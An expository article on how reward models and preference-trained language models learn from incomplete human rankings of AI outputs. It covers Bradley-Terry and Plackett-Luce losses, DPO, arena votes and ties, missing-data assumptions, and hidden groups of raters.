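# Learning from Partially Observed Human Rankings of AI Outputs

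## What is a partially observed ranking of AI outputs?

A partially observed ranking is a record of only some of the comparisons in a person's complete order of preference. AI developers collect many such records by showing a person, the rater, two or more outputs for the same prompt and asking which is better. They use the answers to train new models and to rank existing ones. The answers reflect a latent ranking, which is the complete order the rater would give if they had to rank every output, with rank 1 the best. Raters seldom give it in full. Many see only two outputs, while others name only their favourite or stop ranking where they become unsure.

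### From comparisons to scores

Human rankings are used in training mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally adjusts the language model so that the reward model gives its outputs high scores. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number. It scores outputs in place of human raters, who could not read everything the language model writes during training.

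Raters supply comparisons, while training needs numbers. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If output *i* has score $r_i$ and output *j* has score $r_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The formula gives a probability because raters disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

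Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen output scored 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scored 2 lower, the loss is 2.13, and the training step raises its score relative to the rejected output's.

A model of this kind also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. Suppose raters prefer A to C 73% of the time and A to D 88% of the time, and no one has compared C with D. The model then scores C one point below A and D two points below A, so it predicts that raters would prefer C to D 73% of the time. This prediction may well be right, but it assumes that the formula holds and that nothing about C and D kept raters from comparing them.

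Leaderboards apply the same formula to whole AI systems instead of single outputs. The best known is Arena (formerly LMArena, and earlier Chatbot Arena), a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. According to its *FAQ*, Arena ranks models by Bradley-Terry ratings computed from visitors' votes.

### What each kind of record reveals

In a hypothetical example, four models explain how to read an electricity meter, and a rater's latent ranking of their outputs, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. Four outputs form six pairs and have 24 possible orders. For each kind of record, the table lists the pairs whose order can be determined from the record and the number of complete orders consistent with it.

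| Record | Content | Known pairs | Orders still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D in order | all six | 1 |
| First choice only | A is best | AB, AC, AD | 6 |
| Top-2 ranking | A is best, B second | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD | 2 |
| Best and worst | A is best, D is worst | AB, AC, AD, BD, CD | 2 |
| One pair | A beats B | AB | 12 |
| Tie | A and B marked equal | none | 24 |
| Stopped ranking | rater places A, then B, then ends | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD | 2 |
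| Skipped output | rater orders A, B and D, leaves out C | AB, AD, BD | 4 |

All 24 orders remain possible after the tie because a rater made to choose would put either A or B ahead, and the record doesn't show which. Assuming that tied outputs are adjacent in the latent ranking cuts the number to 12, but that is an extra assumption about how raters use the button.

Records that settle the same number of pairs can leave different numbers of possible orders. A first choice and the skipped-output record each settle three pairs, but the first choice leaves six possible orders and the skipped-output record leaves four. The skipped-output record rules out more orders because its three comparisons form a chain, A over B over D, while those from a first choice only share a winner.

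*Efficient Probabilistic Inference with Partial Ranking Queries* (Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin, 2012) defines a partial ranking as a sorting of all the items into ordered groups. Every item in an earlier group ranks ahead of every item in a later one, and the order within each group is unknown. The number of possible orders is therefore the product of the factorials of the group sizes. With four outputs, a first choice makes groups of one and three, which leaves 3! = 6 possible orders. Choosing the best and worst makes groups of one, two and one, which leaves two. Approving two outputs and rejecting the other two makes two groups of two, which leaves 2! × 2! = 4. A comparison of only A and B does not fit the definition, because C and D belong to no group, and neither does a record with a skipped output.

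The number of complete orders that fit a partial ranking can grow quickly with the number of outputs. A rater who names the best three of nine outputs, in order, settles 21 of the 36 pairs. The other six outputs can still stand in any order below the top three, which leaves 720 possible complete orders.

### Stopped rankings and skipped outputs

Suppose a file holds the entry "A, B" for the electricity-meter prompt. If the rater worked from the top down and stopped after two, C and D both rank below B, and two orders remain. If the rater skipped C and D, the entry shows only that A ranks above B, and twelve orders remain. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues warn against confusing a partial ranking, as in the first case, with a ranking of only a subset of the items, as in the second. Their example of a partial ranking is a search engine, which returns only the top results and implicitly ranks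 everything else behind them.

A rater might skip an output because it is in a language they cannot read or contains code they cannot run. If a rater ranks A over B and skips C and D, either skipped output could be the best of the four. An analyst who assumes the rater stopped after ranking the top two adds four comparisons that the rater never made (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D), and a reward model trained on them will score C and D lower without evidence that they are worse.

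A stopped ranking also differs from a top-2 ranking, even though both reveal the same pairs. The task designer fixes the length of a top-2 ranking in advance for every rater and prompt, whereas the rater chooses where to end a stopped ranking. That choice may depend on C and D, perhaps because the rater found them too similar to separate or too poor to bother ranking.

### How developers collect comparisons

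InstructGPT is the classic case of ranking several outputs at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how the team hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine outputs per prompt. This sped up the work, since ranking four outputs yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36. The reward model's data covered 33,000 training prompts. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. They also asked contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which left those prompts with no comparisons at all.

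Today the usual unit is a single pair of outputs. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the standard record as a prompt, two outputs and a binary label for the preferred one. Raters often see a finer scale, such as Lambert's example of a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which removes the tie, so even an undecided rater has to lean one way. Developers then commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only a chosen and a rejected output.

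Other interfaces produce the kinds of data in other rows of the table. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, and the one the user selects counts as their first choice. A thumbs-up on a single chatbot answer contains no comparison. Some datasets are built from ratings by pairing the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower-rated one and dropping the rest. With four outputs and a clear winner, this keeps one of the six possible pairs.

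It is hard for outsiders to know how the leading laboratories do this. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to produce it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

Arena is more open about its procedure. According to its guide *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, receives outputs from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. The draw is deliberately uneven. In a post from when it was still called LMArena, Arena said that it showed new models and top-voted models more often than others, so some pairs are compared far less often than they would be in a uniform draw. In its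 newer Agent Mode, Arena scores models on feedback from single threads, some of them hundreds of turns long, instead of side-by-side votes.

### Four reasons for the same gap

If the file in the electricity meter example contains no comparison between C and D, there are at least four possible explanations.

A ranking may lack a preference between two outputs for several reasons. Often, no rater saw the two together. This is usual in AI data because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, a dataset covers only a small subset of the possible prompts and outputs, and often at most one person judges each. In other cases, the rater may have read both outputs and judged them equal, or been unable to decide, for example because they give conflicting safety advice that the rater can't check. The rater may also have run out of time or interest before forming a view. The difference between equal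 and undecided matters most for training. Treating undecided as equal would record a verdict the rater never reached, when one output may be much better than the other.

The four cases look alike in many files. The next table, also a made-up example, shows how each would appear in a file of chosen and rejected outputs and in a file of arena votes.

| What happened to C and D | Chosen/rejected file | Arena vote file |
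|---|---|---|
| Never shown together | no row | no row |
| Judged equal | no row | "tie" |
| Rater could not decide | no row | "tie" or no row |
| Rater ran out of time or interest | no row | no row |

The right-hand column follows the format of a dataset of 140,000 conversations released by LMArena (2025). Each row records one vote, which can be a win for either model, a tie, or "both bad". LMArena tells visitors there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure, and the dataset has no row for a conversation without a vote.

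Later processing can merge more categories of vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoded version of these votes, stores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and both a loss and "both bad" as 0. Anyone who uses only these scores will count a "both bad" vote as a loss for one of the models, although the voter expressed no preference between them.

Even a plain tie is hard to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three arena datasets in which roughly 30–40% of votes were draws. Across 106,000 votes, draws were almost no more common between models with similar ratings than between models with different ones. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, as labelled by GPT-4.1. This is decent evidence that a draw is little indication of whether two models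 are equally strong. It is weaker evidence about the outputs, because a strong model and a weak one can both answer an easy prompt perfectly, and a voter who calls that a tie is correct.

An interface can prevent some of the merging by giving raters more options. The evaluation tool described in NVIDIA's *Arena* offers five degrees of preference, including a tie, and separate options to mark both outputs as bad or to skip the match. A skip still doesn't show whether the rater was undecided or bored.

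### Three terms for missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing. Data are *missing at random* when this depends only on observed values. For example, if an interface asks for a second choice only when the rater's first choice was a short output, the missing second choices are missing at random, because the data include the length of each first choice. Despite the name, such gaps can follow a strict rule. Arena's uneven sampling of models also leaves data missing at random, provided that the sampling rule uses only release dates and votes already recorded.

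Data are *missing not at random* when whether a value is missing depends on the unseen values themselves. This happens when a rater stops on reaching two outputs that seem equally bad. Less obviously, it can also happen on a site where people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask specialised questions and also prefer answers full of jargon. If the dataset does not record who is an expert, then which comparisons exist depends on a hidden trait that also shapes the preferences.

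*Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings* (Migali, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) classifies comparisons as missing not at random whenever their absence depends on the positions of the outputs in the latent ranking. This includes every top-2 ranking, because the missing comparison is always between the two lowest-ranked outputs. But under the definition above, a top-2 ranking of fixed length is missing at random, because once A and B are recorded as first and second, the comparison of C with D is certain to be missing, whichever the rater prefers.

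A quantity is *partially identified* when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range. If 70% of raters compare C with D and half of those prefer C, while the other 30% stop before comparing them, the share of all raters who prefer C is between 35% and 65%. Recruiting more raters who behave the same way would not narrow that range. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) describes the general approach as bounding a target by the set of distributions consistent with the data. In political science, *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) applies this approach to ballots on which voters rank only some of the candidates. It treats the unranked candidates' positions as missing and bounds how much a treatment changes a candidate's average rank.

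## How does a model learn from a ranking that stops early?

A model can learn from an unfinished ranking by using only the choices the rater made. The standard tool is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. If the ranking ends after two choices, training uses only those two. This treats the stopping point as if the task designer had set it, which can go wrong when raters decide for themselves where to stop.

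### One choice at a time

Each output has a weight $w_i=e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. The chance that a rater picks an output is its weight divided by the total weight of all outputs still available. With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In a constructed example, outputs A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. The rater picks A first with probability 4/8. The remaining weights add up to 4, so B comes next with probability 2/4. C then beats D half the time, and the last place is automatic:

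$$P(A,B,C,D)=\frac48\times\frac24\times\frac12=0.125$$

Two complete orders fit the top-2 record "A then B", namely A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C. Each has probability 0.125, so the record has probability 0.25. Multiplying the first two choices gives the same answer, 4/8 × 2/4. This always works, because the outputs below the top *k* must fall in some order and the probabilities of their possible orders add up to 1. If we number the *n* outputs so that the ranked ones come first, in order, the probability of a top-*k* ranking is

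$$P(\text{top } k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{r_j}}$$

A record of the best three of nine outputs has 720 possible completions, but this formula needs only three factors.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe an equivalent way to generate such rankings. Each rater's liking for an output is the output's score plus random noise, and the rater sorts the outputs by the result. If the noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.

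Other incomplete records lack this shortcut. If the rater names A as best and D as worst, the middle two can go either way, and the two possible complete orders have probabilities of 0.125 and 0.083. The record's probability is their sum, 0.208. If the rater approves A and B without ordering them, the sum is 0.25 for A then B plus 0.167 for B then A. Such sums can become very long. In an example from Khetan and Oh, a record that shows only which item came in *p*-th place requires a sum over (*p* − 1)! orders for each rater.

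If a rater skips an output for reasons unrelated to its quality, Plackett-Luce leaves that output out of the calculation. If the rater orders A, B and D but skips C, the probability is 4/7 × 2/3 = 0.38, which equals the sum of the probabilities of the four full rankings that keep A, B and D in that order. The entry "A, B" has probability 4/6 = 0.67 if the rater skipped C and D, but 0.25 if the rater stopped after B.

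### The loss for a reward model

As with pairs, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of what the rater did:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i-\log\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{r_j}\right)$$

In the example, "A then B" has a loss of 1.39 and the full order has a loss of 2.08. The difference, 0.69, comes from the choice between C and D.

For each choice, a training step raises the score of the chosen output and lowers the score of each other available output in proportion to its chance of being picked. When the rater picks A, the push is +0.5 on A, −0.25 on B, and −0.125 each on C and D. When the rater then picks B, the push is +0.5 on B and −0.25 each on C and D. The total push is +0.5 on A, +0.25 on B, and −0.375 each on C and D. C and D enter the loss only through their combined weight, so this record contains no information about which of them is better. The model has to learn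 that from other raters who put C or D in their top two, or from similar outputs to other prompts.

### Training the language model directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to produce outputs with high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the language model before preference training. A number β sets how heavily to penalise moving away from the reference. If π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives output *y* for prompt *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the same for the reference, the best possible model satisfies

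$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Calculating *Z*(*x*) would take a lot of computation because it is a sum over every possible output. But it is the same for all outputs to one prompt, so it cancels out of every choice probability. DPO can therefore drop it and use the first term as the score. The language model's own probabilities then replace the reward model's scores.

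For example, suppose β is 0.1. A has twice the weight of B only if training multiplied A's probability by a factor 1,024 times as large as B's, since 1,024<sup>0.1</sup> = 2. Because an output usually has many words, its probability can change this much without a large change in the probability of any one word.

Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss gives ordinary DPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that they also fit the Plackett-Luce model, and Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, work out the version for top-*k* rankings:

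$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

*Mult-DPO* (2026), which adapts DPO to recommender systems, cites PRO and KPO as earlier methods that fit Plackett-Luce to fully ordered candidates. It argues that this approach doesn't suit recommendation data, where a user may like several items and reject several others without ranking the items within either group.

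### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many developers instead split each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss, as the InstructGPT team did. A top-*m* ranking of *k* items yields *m*(2*k* − *m* − 1)/2 pairs, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019).

This works even though a pair appears in the data only if the rater ranked at least one of its members. In the example, A is the first choice with probability 4/8 and B with probability 2/8. The rest of the time, the first choice gives no comparison between them. When one of them comes first, it is A in 4/6 of cases, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for weights of 4 and 2, because the weights of C and D cancel out. The same argument applies to every pair and every later choice, so the fitted scores approach the true ones as data accumulate, a property statisticians call consistency.

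The cancellation requires pairing the chosen output with everything still available. If an analyst pairs the first choice only with the second, A beats B in 60% of their comparisons instead of 67%, and beats C in 64% instead of 80%. Even with unlimited data, A's fitted weight would be 1.75 times C's instead of four times. Keeping only the best and worst outputs exaggerates A's advantage, and A then beats C 94% of the time. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies keep just the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs. Those scores usually come from a reward model, so these exact percentages don't apply, but selecting pairs by their final positions can still distort the results.

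Khetan and Oh state the rule, which they credit to earlier work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues. If an output is paired with any output ranked below it, it must be paired with every output ranked below it, and those pairs must have equal weight. The rule can exclude comparisons that are certainly true. If a rater names A as the best of four outputs and D as the worst, only A's three pairs are safe to use, even though B and C both beat D. If a rater approves two outputs and rejects two, none of the four known pairs qualifies, and the analyst needs the sum over complete orders.

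### How much evidence is in one ranking?

Even when splitting a ranking into pairs gives the right scores on average, the pairs are not independent evidence. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third comparison adds nothing. Six independent comparisons among four outputs could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) makes the general point that pairs can be treated as Bradley-Terry data, but that doing so ignores the dependence between them. Margins of error calculated as though the pairs were independent will therefore be too narrow.

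*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses each output in only one pair, because its statistical tests require the pairs from a ranking to be independent. Four outputs then yield two comparisons instead of six. This would waste data in training, so it is usually better to keep all the pairs and treat each whole ranking as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

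Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. If all the outputs are equally good and raters follow Plackett-Luce, one choice among *m* outputs gives as much Fisher information as 2(1 − 1/*m*) separate comparisons of random pairs. A choice among four is therefore equivalent to 1.5 comparisons, and a choice among three to 1.33. Adding up the choices in a ranking gives the following values.

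| Record | Pairs it contains | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First choice among 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Top 2 of 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Full ranking of 4 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Top 3 of 9 | 21 | 5.2 |
| Full ranking of 9 | 36 | 12.3 |

A single choice never gives more information than two comparisons, however many outputs the rater chooses from. Ranking four outputs gives as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons, but the rater reads only four outputs instead of almost eight. Choosing only the best of four takes more reading than the equivalent 1.5 comparisons, which would require reading three outputs. These figures assume that raters are as careful with nine outputs as with two, which seems optimistic.

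### What the theory says about larger sets

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two losses for full rankings, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that the reward estimates from both losses approach the true reward, and that the full Plackett-Luce loss gives the smaller error once there are enough data. The advantage may be modest. By the same Fisher calculation, when the outputs are equally good, splitting a ranking into pairs retains about 94% of the information in a ranking of four and 88% in a ranking of nine.

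Their guarantees for limited data did not improve with longer rankings. The bound for the full loss even got worse, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, obtained a bound that does improve. Their algorithm chooses which outputs to show by looking for sets about which the current model is most uncertain, on average. After *T* rankings of *K* outputs each, with *d* features, the expected shortfall in reward is at most of order

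$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as *T* grows. Going from pairs to sets of eight halves this bound for the same number of rankings. But *KT* is also the total number of outputs shown, so the bound promises no gain per output read. Lee and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ in the worst case. The two results differ by a factor of √*K*, which leaves room for a better method or a stronger proof.

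They tested sets of two to ten outputs on artificial data and two to seven on real questions and answers, and larger sets gave better results in both. A reward model ranked the answers to the real questions, so the results don't show whether people could rank seven answers as reliably as two. In the artificial test with sets of five, the average shortfall after 200 rounds was 0.04 with the full loss and 0.02 with pairs. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, because the full loss required an extra approximation when choosing which outputs to show, which the pairs version avoided.

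### Experiments on ranking losses

Tang and Feng ran more direct experiments on language models. They generated several outputs per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on different parts of the rankings. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the trained models' outputs against reference answers. The table gives win rates in percent. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 test questions, and its length-controlled score corrects for the tendency of longer answers to win. The last column uses held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts.

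| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 62.4 |
| All pairs from the top 2, DPO | 38.5 | 33.0 | 52.0 |
| First choice, Plackett-Luce | 48.1 | 41.3 | 64.6 |
| Top 2, Plackett-Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 64.0 |

Training on the first choice beat training on a single pair by eight points on AlpacaEval 2, but the gain vanished after the length correction. Adding a second choice made no clear difference. Splitting the top-2 ranking into all its pairs scored 12 points lower on UltraFeedback than using the ranking whole. The small loss of information predicted above can't explain a gap that large. The model may have overfit from repeated use of the same outputs, a problem reported in the InstructGPT paper. Another possible cause is that a reward model's rankings lack the random variation that Plackett-Luce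 assumes.

Tang and Feng's best results came from a different model, Mallows-RMJ, which uses the order of the outputs but not the size of the gaps between them. Each step down a central ranking multiplies an output's chance of being chosen by the same factor. With a factor of one half, the best of four outputs wins 53% of the time and the worst 7%. Trained on the top two of five, this model reached 53.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.2% for first choices, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so these results don't show which length is best. Trained on pairs alone, the same model reached 48.7%, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more here than the length of the ranking.

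In a robotics experiment, neither loss was clearly better. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank images of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. They trained reward models on rankings of three, four or five images, using either the full loss or split pairs, and repeated each test five times. On opening a drawer, the final success rates were 74%, 86% and 81% respectively with the full loss, and 83%, 84% and 89% with split pairs. The largest difference was on pressing a button with rankings of five, where the success rate was 26% with the full loss and 7% with split pairs. This difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The theory suggests that any advantage for either loss would be small, and five repetitions are too few to detect a small advantage.

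### Hidden groups of raters

So far, we have assumed that all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only at random. In practice, some raters may want short answers and others long ones. A single model trained on both groups learns a compromise, which may not be the one a developer would want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences are not enough to learn the average reward across raters. DPO instead favours outputs that win more of their comparisons, so a slight preference can count as much as a strong one.

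Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that a developer cannot, in general, find the groups and train a model for each if each rater makes only one comparison between two outputs, however many raters there are. Their proof uses two groups of equal size with exactly opposite tastes. If one group prefers A to B 80% of the time, the other does so 20% of the time. The combined rate is 50% for every pair, the same as in a population where nobody has a preference.

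Adding a third output can help distinguish raters who disagree from raters who are indifferent. In a constructed example, one group gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1, and an equally large group gives them 1, 2 and 4. Every pair is still split 50–50. But when raters choose the best of all three, A and C each win 36% of the time and B only 29%, whereas indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time. B wins less often because neither group gives it the highest weight, which can't be seen from comparisons of two outputs.

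Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that having each rater pick the best of three outputs just once, without ordering the other two, is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem's conditions are demanding. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, the features must vary freely across the outputs shown, and the choice of which outputs to show must be unrelated to the rater's tastes. The theorem also places a technical limit on how extreme tastes can be.

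Many varied comparisons from the same rater would also solve the problem, but the number needed grows with the number of features. For the 2,048 features that Lee and colleagues used, each rater would need to make at least 2,048 comparisons.

To test the idea, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice between phrases. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, repeatedly estimates which group each person belongs to and trains a separate model for each group. When people chose among three phrases instead of two, the best model for each of the opposite groups predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, up from 52% and 55%. Accuracy for the third group fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Adding an option therefore helped the opposite groups, as expected from the theory, though some of the gain may come from the extra information in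 a choice among three. Models trained with the true groups known reached 71–77%, so EM-DPO was still far from finding the groups accurately, even though they can be found in principle.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches what looks like a less hopeful conclusion. It studies mixtures of Plackett-Luce models, with one model for each group of raters, and adapts an earlier proof that rankings of *m* outputs cannot in general identify *k* groups if *m* ≤ 2*k* − 1. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four outputs, and four groups need at least eight. In the paper's example, half the raters rank A, B, C, D and half rank B, A, D, C. Swapping the last two outputs in each ranking leaves the mix of rankings for any three outputs unchanged, because rankings of three outputs can't reveal whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

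The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Li and colleagues' limit applies when each group can score every output independently. In Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem, the features connect a rater's preferences across outputs, so the rater's choices among some outputs give information about their choices among others. Which result matters more in practice depends on whether a fairly simple set of features explains what people like.

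MoPLEx tries to overcome the limit by making the rankings longer. It generates extra outputs with the base language model and places them, unordered, below everything the rater ranked. The result has the form of a top-*k* ranking, so the top-*k* formula applies. Li and colleagues prove that the groups become identifiable if there are at least as many extra outputs as groups and the extra outputs have different scores within each group.

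MoPLEx was tested on UltraFeedback, with its four rating criteria treated as four groups, and on the Persona dataset, which has 12 demographic profiles. It assigned 71% of UltraFeedback rankings to the right group, while mixtures of Bradley-Terry models assigned about 27% correctly, barely better than guessing. On Persona, MoPLEx got 57% right, compared with 18–20% for the mixtures. It also predicted 75% of pairs correctly on UltraFeedback, compared with 63% for the best alternative. Without the generated outputs, MoPLEx's accuracy on those pairs fell to 71%.

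This approach's weakness is that no rater has seen the extra outputs. Persona contains only pairs, and MoPLEx can turn one comparison into a ranking of 32 outputs, nearly all of it assumed. Li and colleagues used trained ranking models on UltraFeedback to check the assumption that generated outputs are worse than existing ones, and the models agreed for more than 81% of the generated outputs. The data may wrongly rank the rest, almost a fifth, below existing outputs.

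Dividing raters into the right number of groups would still not explain every disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers even splits that arise because raters have no clear preference but must pick a side. Two opposed groups need two models, or at least a deliberate compromise, but if most raters can't tell the outputs apart, a "tie" button would be more useful.

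## When can the missing part of a ranking be ignored?

An analyst can ignore the missing part of a ranking if raters who have given the same list so far are equally likely to stop, regardless of how they would order the remaining outputs. The top-*k* formula then gives the right scores even though each rater chose where to stop. Few analysts check this condition. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) points out that most methods for learning from rankings do not account for how a full ranking became incomplete.

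### Separating the list from the decision to stop

Suppose a rater ranks A, then B, and then stops. The probability of this record is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{A, B, stop})=P(\text{A, B})\times P(\text{stop}\mid\text{A, B})$$

The first factor is the top-2 probability, which is 0.25 if A, B, C and D have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 as before. The second is the chance that a rater whose top two are A and B stops there. Because the training loss is a negative logarithm, it is the sum of the top-2 loss and a term for stopping. If the stopping term doesn't involve the scores, it doesn't affect which scores fit best, and the analyst can leave it out.

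Any stopped ranking can be split in this way, but the scores may be hidden in the second factor. That factor is an average over the complete orders the rater might have in mind:

$$P(\text{stop}\mid\text{A, B})=\sum_{R}P(R\mid\text{A, B})\,P(\text{stop}\mid R)$$

Here *R* is either A, B, C, D or A, B, D, C. If 30% of raters stop in either case, the average stopping rate is 30% whatever the scores of C and D. If 10% of raters who prefer C to D stop, and 50% of those who prefer D to C stop, the average depends on how many raters prefer C to D, which the scores are meant to describe.

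Donald Rubin worked out the general conditions for ignoring missing data in 1976, and *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) restates them. The data must be missing at random, and the parameters that govern the gaps must be distinct from those that govern the data, meaning that learning one set would rule out no values of the other. *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) extends the result to records that narrow a value down to a set of possibilities, as a stopped ranking does.

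Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians had used "missing at random" in two senses. In the weaker sense, the condition applies only to the gaps that actually occurred. This is enough to compare how well different scores explain one dataset. Claims about bias and margins of error also concern other datasets the same raters might have produced, so they require the stronger sense, in which the condition holds for every list a rater could have given.

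### When the task fixes the length

The simplest case is a ranking whose length is set in advance, such as a top-2 ranking. The chance of stopping at that length is always 1, so the stopping term is zero. The missing part can also be ignored if the length is chosen at random, or if it depends on the rater's patience, as long as patience is unrelated to which outputs the rater prefers.

When a ranking has an upper limit rather than a fixed length, people can stop before they reach it. In San Francisco's June 2018 election, voters could rank up to three candidates for an office, according to the city's information card *Ranked-Choice Voting* (2018). The limit explains why a ballot with three names ends there, but a voter who ranked only one candidate could have continued. The newer equipment described in *San Francisco's voting system* (2019) accepts up to ten names, so where a ballot ends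 depends more on the voter.

### When stopping depends on the outputs already ranked

Suppose that raters who put A first always stop there, perhaps because A answers the prompt so well that the rest seem irrelevant, while all other raters rank all four outputs. List length is then strongly related to preference, but the missing part is still ignorable because the decision to stop depends only on the raters' recorded first choice, not on how they would have ordered B, C and D.

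The scores are correct because every recorded choice still follows the Plackett-Luce odds. As the weights imply, A is the first choice with probability 4/8, and when B comes first, A is next with probability 4/6. There are fewer second choices to learn from, but the recorded ones are not distorted. Splitting the rankings into pairs also still works if each chosen output is paired with every other output available at the time.

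In this example, an analyst who discarded the short lists would put A and B in the wrong order. Raters as a whole prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, but A beats B in only a third of the complete rankings and never comes first in any of them. Duchin and Tapp (2026) note in *An autocomplete model for elections* that earlier research on elections sometimes used only complete ballots. These make up about 11.6% of the votes in their main dataset, which comes from Scottish local elections.

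Real voters seem to stop ranking at different points depending on their first choice. Huang, Kapoor and Guestrin (2014), in *Riffled Independence for Efficient Inference with Partial Rankings*, studied more than 60,000 ballots from the Irish constituency of Meath in 2002, where most voters ranked only some of the 14 candidates. To fit their model, they assumed that a ballot's length does not depend on the voter's ranking. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails, for example because people who rank Sinn Féin first in Irish elections are more likely to rank nobody else.

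That pattern breaks their assumption, but it need not bias the results. If all voters who put Sinn Féin first are equally likely to stop, whatever they think of the other parties, the missing choices are missing at random. If those who stop are mainly the ones who dislike every other party equally, while those with a clear second choice go on, the missing choices are not missing at random. We can't tell from the ballots which explanation is right, because they don't record what the voters who stopped thought of the other parties.

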